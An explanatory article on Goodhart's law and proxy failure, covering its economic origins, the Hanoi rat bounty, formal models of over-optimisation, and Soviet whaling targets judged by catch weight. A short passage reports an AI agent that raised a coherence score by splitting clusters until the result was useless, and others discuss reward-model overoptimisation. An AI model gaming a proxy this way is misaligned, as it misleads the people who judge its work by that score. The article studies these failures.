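# Goodhart's law in automated systems: when a growing workload is taken for progress

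## What Goodhart's law says, and why counts of work are prone to it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical link between a measure and something people care about tends to break once somebody uses the measure for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975 while working at the Bank of England. Researchers in education, management, ecology and machine learning have found the same pattern, some of them before Goodhart did.

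The *goal* is what the people who run or use a system want from it, such as healthy patients or a city with fewer rats. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal to judge, reward or steer the system. Many proxies are counts of work, such as tickets closed or lines of code written. They measure *workload*, the amount of work a system takes on or performs, whether or not that work is useful. Workload can keep growing after the amount of useful work has stopped growing, and nobody can tell this from the count alone.

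### A remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted the money supply instead. The money supply can be measured in several ways, depending on which kinds of deposit are included. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online, Goodhart says each country tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart found it remarkable that it seemed worst in exactly the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

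Britain had similar trouble after 1971, when the Bank of England moved away from direct ceilings on bank lending and set out to steer credit through interest rates and market operations. The same reform ended a cartel among the big London banks. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that the cartel had fixed the pattern of interest rates for decades, so no one had experience of what would happen when the pattern moved. He called the results "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume, lists that paper as the first to refer to the law.

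Goodhart originally wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this more or less as a joke, and says he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

It is a narrower claim than the one most people now have in mind. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains it with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation would disappear, because it held only while nobody was using it to control births. Banks have even more ways around a control than couples do, since they can "easily devise new types of financial assets" (quoted in McIntyre, 2000).

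### Campbell's law and Strathern's sentence

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, contains what people now call Campbell's law. According to this law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that the process being measured deteriorates along with the measure.

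One of Campbell's examples involves a count of work. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick interviews that did job-seekers little good. Judging staff by the number of people they placed in jobs also caused problems, because they then concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

Campbell conceded that most of the evidence was anecdotal, but one of the anecdotes is a good one. In Chicago, the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had made no use of the census until recently. If that explains the difference, using a figure corrupts it, and careful collection only partly protects it.

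The most quoted version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People usually credit it to Goodhart, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to page 308 of that article, where the subject is examination performance. She argued there that the more a good degree becomes an expectation, the less it helps to tell students apart. Strathern was following the scholar Keith Hoskin, who had already taken Goodhart's remark from economics and applied it to the study of accountability.

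Strathern's sentence is shorter and much more general than Goodhart's. Taken literally, it is also too strong, because many targets remain passable measures. Goodhart hedged his claim with "will tend to".

### Proxy failure

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) try to explain when a measure fails and how badly. They group Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and a dozen related ideas under the name *proxy failure*.

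In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared bubonic plague began paying rat-catchers for each dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the rat population underground seemed no smaller. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to everybody. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed. Some residents set up rat farms. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the number of rats in the city surged.

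John and colleagues reduce the story to four parts. A regulator (the colonial government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). The regulator can rarely do without the proxy. Nobody could run a continuous census of rats, and even a perfect census would not have shown which resident to pay. A regulator also cannot foresee every way of earning the reward. Anyone who must consistently choose the better of two options is in effect ranking them on a single scale.

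On this account, a pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold together. First, the regulator pays, promotes or selects by the proxy. The higher the stakes, the greater the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a person, firm or algorithm pushes the proxy up. Second, the system is complicated enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. A resident of Hanoi could get a tail by killing a wild rat or by breeding a tame one. Ways that bypass the goal often seem to take less effort, so a search for ways to raise the proxy tends to end up on them. John and colleagues admit that the link between complexity and failure still needs a rigorous test, though machine-learning researchers have begun to state such conditions mathematically.

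A proxy can fail without *gaming*, which is deliberately raising a measure by means that do not serve the goal. Blind selection will find such means too. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a recent case. Developers gave an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results) the job of improving a hierarchy of clusters by raising a coherence score. Making more and smaller clusters raised the score, so the agent did this until the deepest levels held a single item each and the hierarchy was useless. The developers then added a limit and another measure. The agent followed its instructions throughout, but in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations it never met all three of the developers' criteria for a usable result.

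John and colleagues use "failure" as in "market failure", to mean that the proxy and the goal diverge, often only partially, and not that the system has stopped working altogether. A regulator may tolerate some noise, and inflated grades may still rank students correctly. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal by cause and effect that nobody can fake them, and a regulator that is itself under pressure, such as a firm in a competitive market, cannot keep using a bad proxy indefinitely. Proxy failure in the strict sense, which is the one that matters for a growing workload, is the extreme case in which raising the proxy leaves the goal no better off, or worse.

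The count of dead rats in Hanoi is a popular illustration of Goodhart's law, but a social psychologist disputed it in one of the commentaries that the journal printed with the article. The psychologist saw the count as one of many exploitative practices by which the French were trying to build an ideal France in Asia, rather than as a faulty proxy. French sewers in a tropical climate were a perfect home for rats, so the goal was impossible from the start. On this view, the residents who farmed rats for their tails were keeping everyone happy under rules that nobody could fulfil.

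This may well be historically accurate, and it shifts much of the blame from the measure to the people who chose the goal. But the bounty was still flawed, because officials paid for tails whether or not there were fewer rats. The commentary is more useful for its wider argument that a bad proxy can last for decades because it gives people an illusion of accomplishment. John and colleagues expect competition or collapse to eliminate many such proxies, though a rising count is very reassuring until that happens.

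### Four ways for a proxy to break

The best-known classification of the mechanisms is in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It developed from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four variants using height and basketball skill.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised them. For example, height helps in basketball, but when Garrabrant wrote, the best player was 6 feet 3 inches tall and would probably have beaten a random seven-footer. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of a high score's distance above the mean comes from the goal. Every inexact proxy has this problem. Regressional failure is the mildest of the four because a higher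 score still means a better result on average, though by less than it appears.

In *extremal* failure, the measure tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this variant is harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it scales up.

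*Causal* failure happens when someone tries to reach a goal by raising a proxy that is only a symptom of the goal or shares a cause with it. A person who takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an example closer to counts of work: if informative answers tend to be both long and good, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test for this variant is whether the failure disappears when one only picks among cases that already have a high proxy value, without acting to raise it.

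The last variant, *adversarial* failure, requires a second party with aims of its own, like the aspiring professional who lies about their height. The rat farmers of Hanoi are another example, and Garrabrant thinks most of what Goodhart originally had in mind also belongs in this category. The four variants often occur together.

### Why counts of work are weak proxies

Programme evaluators commonly distinguish between inputs, activity, outputs and outcomes. *Inputs* are the resources used, such as staff hours and software licences at a company's help desk. *Activity* is what the staff do with them, such as answering calls and writing replies. *Outputs* are the finished units, here the tickets closed, where a ticket is the record of one customer's request. *Outcomes* are the changes people wanted, such as a customer being able to log in again. The goal is nearly always an outcome, while counts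 of work measure inputs, activity or outputs. At each step between a count and the outcome, an increase in one may fail to produce an improvement in the next.

Organisations count work anyway because counting takes almost no effort. The ticketing software records every closure automatically, but to find out whether the customer can log in, somebody has to ask, or wait a week to see whether the customer writes again.

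A count also has no natural ceiling. The share of customers with a solved problem cannot exceed 100 per cent, so staff at a desk that reaches 98 know they have little left to gain. The number of closed tickets can keep doubling. It never shows that the desk has done enough, and staff can always push it into the extreme range where old relationships stop holding. Soviet planners, who set factories targets by weight or by number of items, had this problem on a national scale.

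A count of work does not fall when the work becomes useless, because a useless closure adds one to the total just as a useful one does. Even a workload made up entirely of waste produces an ordinary-looking count, with no absurd reading to reveal the problem. The count is informative only while the useful share of the work stays roughly constant, and that share tends to change once people or software start pushing the count up.

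In a hypothetical example, a help desk closes 1,000 tickets a week, and 900 of these closures solve somebody's problem. The company then installs software that splits each incoming message into separate tickets, one for each question it seems to contain, so that specialists can work on them in parallel. The desk now closes 3,000 tickets a week, but the number of closures that solve a problem falls to 850. Staff spend much of the day opening, labelling and closing fragments, and two halves of one problem often go to two people, neither of whom can see the whole of it.

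| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed per week | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Useful closures | 900 | 850 |
| Useless closures | 100 | 2,150 |
| Useful share | 90% | 28% |

Network engineers call the quantities in the first two rows *throughput*, the rate at which a system completes any work, and *goodput*, the rate at which it completes useful work. The desk's throughput tripled while its goodput fell by almost 6 per cent. This is proxy failure in the strict sense, and of the causal kind, because the software raised the count without affecting the customers' problems. Nobody lied or did careless work. If the company paid staff a bonus for each closure, they would have a reason to split tickets by hand as well, and the failure would also become adversarial.

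Counting only useful closures would help, but someone has to decide which ones are useful. If that decision is based on a customer survey, the survey score is also a proxy, and staff can learn to ask for five stars.

The count also distorts any figure calculated from it. Suppose the desk costs £18,000 a week before and after the change. The cost per ticket drops from £18 to £6, while the cost per solved problem rises from £20 to a little over £21. A manager who sees only the cost per ticket will conclude that the software has paid for itself, and may well order it for the other offices.

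## When pushing a proxy up makes the goal worse

An imperfect proxy does not always fail. Height predicts basketball skill, and a help desk that closes no tickets is probably not helping anyone. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have studied when raising an imperfect proxy does harm. In some of their models, the harm comes from errors in the measure. In others, it comes from valuable things the measure omits or from the limited attention of the people doing the work.

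### Thin and heavy tails

The simplest model is M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error, the gap between the two. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats optimisation as selecting the options with the highest M from a large number, such as research papers or strategic plans. A higher cutoff means greater optimisation pressure. The effect on G depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Very large errors almost never occur in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but they do occur occasionally in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

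Suppose every option has a true worth between 0 and 1, and its proxy score adds a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To pass a bar of 3, a perfect option needs an error of at least 2 and a worthless one needs an error of at least 3, so the perfect option is about 17 times as likely to pass. At a bar of 5 it is about 110 times as likely, so raising the bar continues to favour good options.

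If the errors instead follow a power law (here with a decay exponent of 3.5), the perfect option is still almost six times as likely as a worthless one to pass a bar of 2. At a bar of 100 its advantage is only 2.5 per cent, because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99. The options that pass are then close to a random sample, so their average worth is about what it would be with no selection.

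Before that point, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative. When a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, it tends to do so by a margin proportional to the threshold. A worthless option can pass only through error, so it needs a larger error than a good option does and tends to overshoot by more. With a threshold of 10, the worthless options that pass score 16.7 on average and the perfect ones 16.0. Among the options that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers can fall to about −0.5.

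They also derive a rule of thumb for errors of this kind. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, which most organisations would be very happy with, they should not select more narrowly than the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, though. In an example where the goal also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, the reversal came only when about one option in four million was selected. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options.

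*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) separately proved a similar result for error that is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, extreme selection on the proxy leaves the goal no better than no selection. If the error's tail is thin enough, stronger selection raises the goal without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

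When a proxy's error is independent of the goal, it can cancel all the benefit of selection, but it cannot push the average goal below where it started, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing. For the goal to end up worse, large errors have to be more common where the goal is low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs such a case, with a thin-tailed goal and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the bar for selection rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter with a decay exponent of 3, and to an eighth with an exponent of 4.

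If goal and error are both normal, dependence matters much less. As long as the goal varies more than the error, it keeps rising with the bar, and dependence only changes how fast. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as the bar goes up:

| Case | The proxy at the top of the range | The expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays informative | Reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Becomes uninformative | Still reaches its maximum |
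| Weak | May or may not stay informative | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | May or may not stay informative | Falls to its minimum |

The case is benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the power-law example with worth between 0 and 1, which the table calls weak, is strong in their terms. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a gradual change from useless to "actively harmful" optimisation as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

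There is little evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers roughly as a person would, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They add that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice.

Counts of work seem more exposed to this reversal. A clerk who pads the figures by hand might add a few dozen tickets a week, but a script can add a million, while the number of customers with a real problem stays limited. This resembles the case of a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error, in which raising the proxy can make the goal worse.

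El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are especially likely where there is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output returns as its input. They built a toy simulation of a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift the user's tastes. The measure of user satisfaction was accurate except that it underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best algorithm scored 56,539. They call the result suggestive rather than compelling, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 in testing doesn't guarantee that choosing the algorithm with the best measure will serve the goal.

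### What the proxy leaves out

In the error model, an option's worth is fixed, and selection only decides which options to keep. Proxies more often fail because effort put into the proxy is taken from something else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, all of which people value. The proxy covers only some of them. Each feature has a minimum value, and a shared limit, such as money or attention, prevents them all from growing at once.

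They prove that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every feature the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would not change the proxy, but would free some of the shared resource. Using that resource for a feature the proxy covers would raise the proxy, so the proxy cannot have been at its maximum.

In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designers of a recommender care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the recommender increases the proxy, the total of all four values rises for a while, levels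 off and then falls. The total also fell in the end with every other pair of values as the proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives a smaller example with two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The same example can model workload. Suppose a team has 20 hours to divide between production and care, with at least one hour for each. Each hour of production yields one unit of work, and each hour of care adds one point to the usefulness of every unit. Useful work is the number of units times their usefulness. If x is the base-2 logarithm of the number of units and y is the base-2 logarithm of their usefulness, the 20-hour limit is the same as Neth's limit, and x + y is the base-2 logarithm of useful work.

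| Units | Usefulness per unit | Useful work | x (proxy) | y | x + y (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 36 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The team does best with 10 units, at usefulness 10. Going from 10 units to 12 loses almost no useful work, so nobody is likely to worry at that stage. Most of the damage comes at the end. Going from x = 4 to x = 4.25 raises the proxy by 6 per cent and cuts true value from 6 to 4.25. In the team's terms, three more units destroy 70 per cent of the useful work.

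Whether pushing volume does harm also depends on where the team starts. A team that begins with 8 units of usefulness 8 (x = y = 3) has four idle hours. If it spends them on production, useful work rises from 64 to 96, and the manager will feel that the decision was right. If the manager keeps pushing volume, useful work ends at 19. But a team that begins with 4 units of usefulness 4 (x = y = 2) starts with only 16, so even the worst row of the table is a slight improvement.

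Neth's example of workload is a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first this probably helps the research a little. Later the department floods journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research becomes less significant and less original.

The model depends on volume and usefulness competing for the same resource. If people learn to produce better units by producing more of them, the two can rise together for quite some time, and the danger is smaller than the model predicts.

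### How bad it gets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, *compactness*, under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm. It requires that, for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the minimum values of the features. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either beyond the resource limit or bad. Under this condition, if some omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level.

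Neth thinks compactness is too weak a condition because the harm also depends on how low the omitted feature can go. The example with x and y satisfies compactness, yet a start at (2, 2) ends in a small gain because y stops at zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. The team's useful work is such a case because it can't fall below zero. Compactness therefore fails for the third column of the table, even though volume still ruins the team's work.

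Neth offers two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to a best possible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The team meets Minimal Balance wherever it starts, and it meets Actual Balance if it starts at 8 and 8 but not if it starts at 4 and 4.

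These conditions are easier to apply than compactness because they require only a ranking of states, or even only knowledge of which states are best. A help desk meets Actual Balance if no one would trade it for a desk that closes as many tickets as possible, each as useless as possible. Most decent desks would meet it. A desk that already does almost nothing for its customers might not, and a crude volume target could even help there.

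Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained by maximising the proxy. In the example, this gap is about 2.4. By the same reasoning, finding out and pursuing what people really want is worthwhile if doing so uses up less value than that. But all of these results describe the long run, and they don't show how soon the decline begins.

### Paying for one task among several

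Unlike an idealised optimiser, employees usually do some good work that nobody rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built this into an economic model of incentives in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, or several aspects of one task, and is content to work up to a point without extra pay.

Their central example is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can easily measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to them without those two. For a flat fee, the contractor works a comfortable number of hours and does not mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to spend all the hours on it, because time spent on courtesy or detail earns nothing extra. The best contract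 is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus.

Economists had usually attributed weak incentives to workers' dislike of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. The result is so extreme because, in their model, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another. In a milder version of the model, the best bonus shrinks when tasks compete for effort and grows when doing one makes the other easier. Paying teachers by test results would do less harm if drilling basic skills also made it easier to teach creative thinking.

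Piece rates are the clearest application of the model to workload. If a factory can count its output but cannot easily judge quality, paying by the piece may raise volume but lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms which use them often monitor quality carefully. This fits the model, though managers could have adopted the practice through trial and error or for other reasons.

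Besides weakening the incentive, they suggest restricting competing activities and separating the tasks, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Separation works when the tasks are running a machine and maintaining it. It helps less when the neglected aspect is the usefulness of each unit, because whoever writes a reply also determines how useful it is. An inspector could check the replies, but that would amount to measuring their usefulness.

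A flat fee also works only on people, because it relies on the contractor's willingness to do unrewarded work. An algorithm that adjusts a program purely by its proxy score has no equivalent, and if the score were constant, the algorithm would have no basis for making changes.

### Changing the proxy, adding proxies and stopping early

An obvious response is to change the proxy whenever it starts to mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value a small increase in it would add, relative to how much of the shared limit that increase would use. In Neth's example, at x = 4 and y = 2, y is four times as sensitive as x. At that point, a manager should stop rewarding volume and reward usefulness until the two are equal at 10 and 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people keep updating the proxy to target the most and least sensitive features, and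 the optimiser holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

Neth objects that somebody would have to measure every feature, and its effect on true value, in every state along the way. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Holding unmeasured features constant is at least as hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a version that guarantees gradual improvement without holding those features constant, but it needs an optimiser that wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people correcting it. If the optimiser can waste resources freely, the only safe plan in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes avoid failure.

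Using several proxies at once is less demanding. Majka and El-Mhamdi hope that combining them will average out some of the error, and machine-learning researchers already do something similar. Averaging helps only if the proxies do not share the same errors. A help desk that adds "replies sent" to "tickets closed" has two measures of volume, and splitting tickets would raise both. In the resource model, adding proxies covers more features, but any feature still left out goes to its minimum, so at least one proxy has to track usefulness.

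Capping the proxy is another option when its errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure they describe. For example, a company could credit a desk with no more than three tickets per customer per week. To choose the cap, it needs to know roughly the highest plausible number. The cap would not address the quality of the tickets below it.

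The last remedy is to stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied this remedy in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The programs trained on imperfect versions of the true reward, and in 19.3 per cent of the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased.

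Their explanation is geometric. All the possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which it increases fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and the same risk arises at each further face the path meets.

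Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. As training goes on, the proxy increases less and less for a given change in behaviour. The rule stops training once that gain falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. This prevented the decline in every one of their tests. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any plausible true reward would begin to fall.

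Using the rule requires an upper bound on the angle, which could come from experts who judge a sample of behaviour. If the bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. A help desk that wrongly believed its ticket count was a close proxy might get no warning, because splitting tickets is a small change in procedure that raises the count steeply.

Another way to hold back is to limit how capable the optimiser is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a fixed proxy that scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy does worse than acting at random, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An untrained robot that moves at random, for example, falls over and lies there,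 which is useless but harmless. Limiting the optimiser's capability by the right amount produces valuable results, but someone still has to find that amount, presumably by observing the results.

Neth's preferred strategy, "chill optimization", is the least demanding. People build the best proxy they can, push it up until things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. Neth concedes that even this can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed and things may get worse for unrelated reasons.

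High volume also makes a fall in the number of useful results harder to detect from a sample. The help desk went from 900 useful closures out of 1,000 a week to 850 out of 3,000. If its manager phoned the customers behind 50 randomly chosen closures, the fall in the useful share from 90 to 28 per cent would be obvious. But the same 50 calls would be consistent with anything from about 500 to 1,200 useful closures a week, so the manager could not tell whether the desk was helping more people or fewer. Telling 850 from 900 would take thousands of calls.

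## Whales by weight: Soviet production targets

From 1948 until the 1970s, Soviet whaling fleets killed about 180,000 whales in breach of an international convention their government had signed. The ministry in charge judged the fleets mainly by the total weight of the whales they caught. That weight rose for years, while crews threw much of the catch back into the sea and several whale populations collapsed.

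### From the ministry to the harpooner

The Soviet state owned its whaling fleets, and the planning committee, Gosplan, drew up their production targets, as it did for every other industry. A fleet consisted of a factory ship, where workers cut up the whales and boiled down the blubber, and up to 25 smaller catcher boats with harpoon guns. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), reconstructed the system from formerly secret industry reports and from interviews with whalers and biologists.

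Each fleet had five-year, annual and monthly targets. Workers who met the monthly target received a bonus of 25 per cent of their salary, or 60 per cent if they beat it by 20 per cent. Each month counted separately, so a crew that did very well in January had no reason to slow down in February.

The most important target was for *gross output*, the total weight of the whales caught. The same ministry ran whaling and fishing, and both industries used this measure. A tonne of fish yields nearly a tonne of product, so the weight of a trawler's catch is a reasonable proxy for how much it produces. But whalers discarded much or most of each whale. Whales were also too big to weigh, so whalers measured each one's length and looked up its weight in a standard table.

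A good season often led to a higher target. In 1961–62 the ministry asked the *Sovetskaya Rossia* fleet for 128,500 tonnes, and the fleet caught 141,939. The next target was 138,150 tonnes, and the fleet caught 153,985. Because much of this success came from the North Pacific, the ministry also doubled the fleet's target there. The ministry set targets differently from year to year, and some increases had no obvious connection with the last catch. But in general, a crew that earned its bonus one year had to kill more whales to earn it again.

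Alfred Berzin was a biologist who first sailed with the whalers in 1955 and later ran the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok. His posthumous memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), describes the production targets as a "bewitched circle" in which nobody dared to miss the plan, and anyone who met it received the gratitude of the chiefs and a higher plan for the following year.

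This gave crews a reason not to exceed their targets by much. Ivashchenko and Brownell's team found only one fleet that had beaten an annual target by 20 per cent, although most of the reports they had were from the North Pacific. Former Soviet biologists said that crews in the 1970s were careful about how much they recorded, partly because the ministry might raise the next target.

Managers passed the pressure down to individual boats and shifts. Catcher boats competed with each other, as did the teams of flensers who stripped the carcasses. On a record day aboard the factory ship *Slava*, one shift processed 25½ whales and the other 24½. Captains who fell behind risked demotion, and ordinary workers risked losing some of the best-paid jobs in the country. Harpooners were harder to replace, but managers still blamed them by name in the fleet's reports.

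In August 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet missed its monthly target. In September its scouts found a group of North Pacific right whales, a protected species, off the island of Sakhalin. The catchers killed the whole group, 126 animals, in about a week. The fleet beat that month's gross-output target by 69 per cent.

### What became of the carcass

Catchers often hunted 200 nautical miles from the factory ship, and many whales were rotten by the time they arrived. Workers hauled them aboard, measured them and recorded them, which was enough for them to count toward gross output. Often the workers took only the blubber and threw the rest overboard. Some carcasses were in such bad condition that they threw them back whole. They also took only the blubber from fresh whales when the bone-meal store was full or too many other whales were waiting.

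Fleets also had targets for particular products, and often met them. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossia* froze 77 per cent more meat for human consumption than its plan required. Still, all the blubber, meat, bone meal and liver on its production list came to about 39,000 tonnes, a little over a quarter of the whales' weight. Some of the difference must be water, which workers removed by boiling and drying.

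The *Dalniy Vostok* fleet shows more clearly how gross output and useful output could diverge. In 1964 it beat its gross-output target by 16 per cent, but it produced 19 per cent less edible blubber than planned and more than three times the planned amount of the best industrial blubber. Edible blubber came from baleen whales, which were getting scarce, and industrial blubber came from sperm whales, but a tonne of either counted equally towards the gross-output target.

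In June 1965 the fleet's catchers often killed more whales than the factory ship could process. Carcasses waited so long that workers could freeze less than half of the products, and the fleet missed its target for frozen goods. Killing more whales that month may well have left the country with less usable meat. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the building contractor would predict roughly this result, since the bonus led crews to put more effort into killing and less into care of the catch.

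The evidence that whalers wasted whales is much stronger than the evidence that there was little demand for the products they kept. The Soviet Union badly needed fats and oil after the Second World War, which was one reason it sent a fleet to the Antarctic in 1946. Ivashchenko and colleagues write that there was later little demand for many of the products, but they give no sales figures. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that in the early 1960s it cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much to make whale oil as to buy it. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), reject this comparison because it used European prices and the false Soviet catch figures. Internal reports suggest that the big new fleets made a profit until the late 1960s, but the state set the prices, so it is unclear what that profit meant.

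### The secret records

The 1946 whaling convention set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which limited catches and protected some species. Soviet officials sent false figures abroad and kept more accurate ones at home, marked secret. The table compares the two sets for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
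| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,778 | at least 338,336 |

The reported number of fin whales is too high because officials overstated catches of this legal species to hide catches of illegal ones. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales worldwide and did not report 178,726 of them.

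Crews filled in a "passport" for every whale, recording its species, length, sex and position. The rules required research institutes to destroy these forms after a few months. The biologist Dmitriy Tormosov thought this an unacceptable waste of data and secretly kept more than 57,000 of the forms, covering 15 years of one fleet's work.

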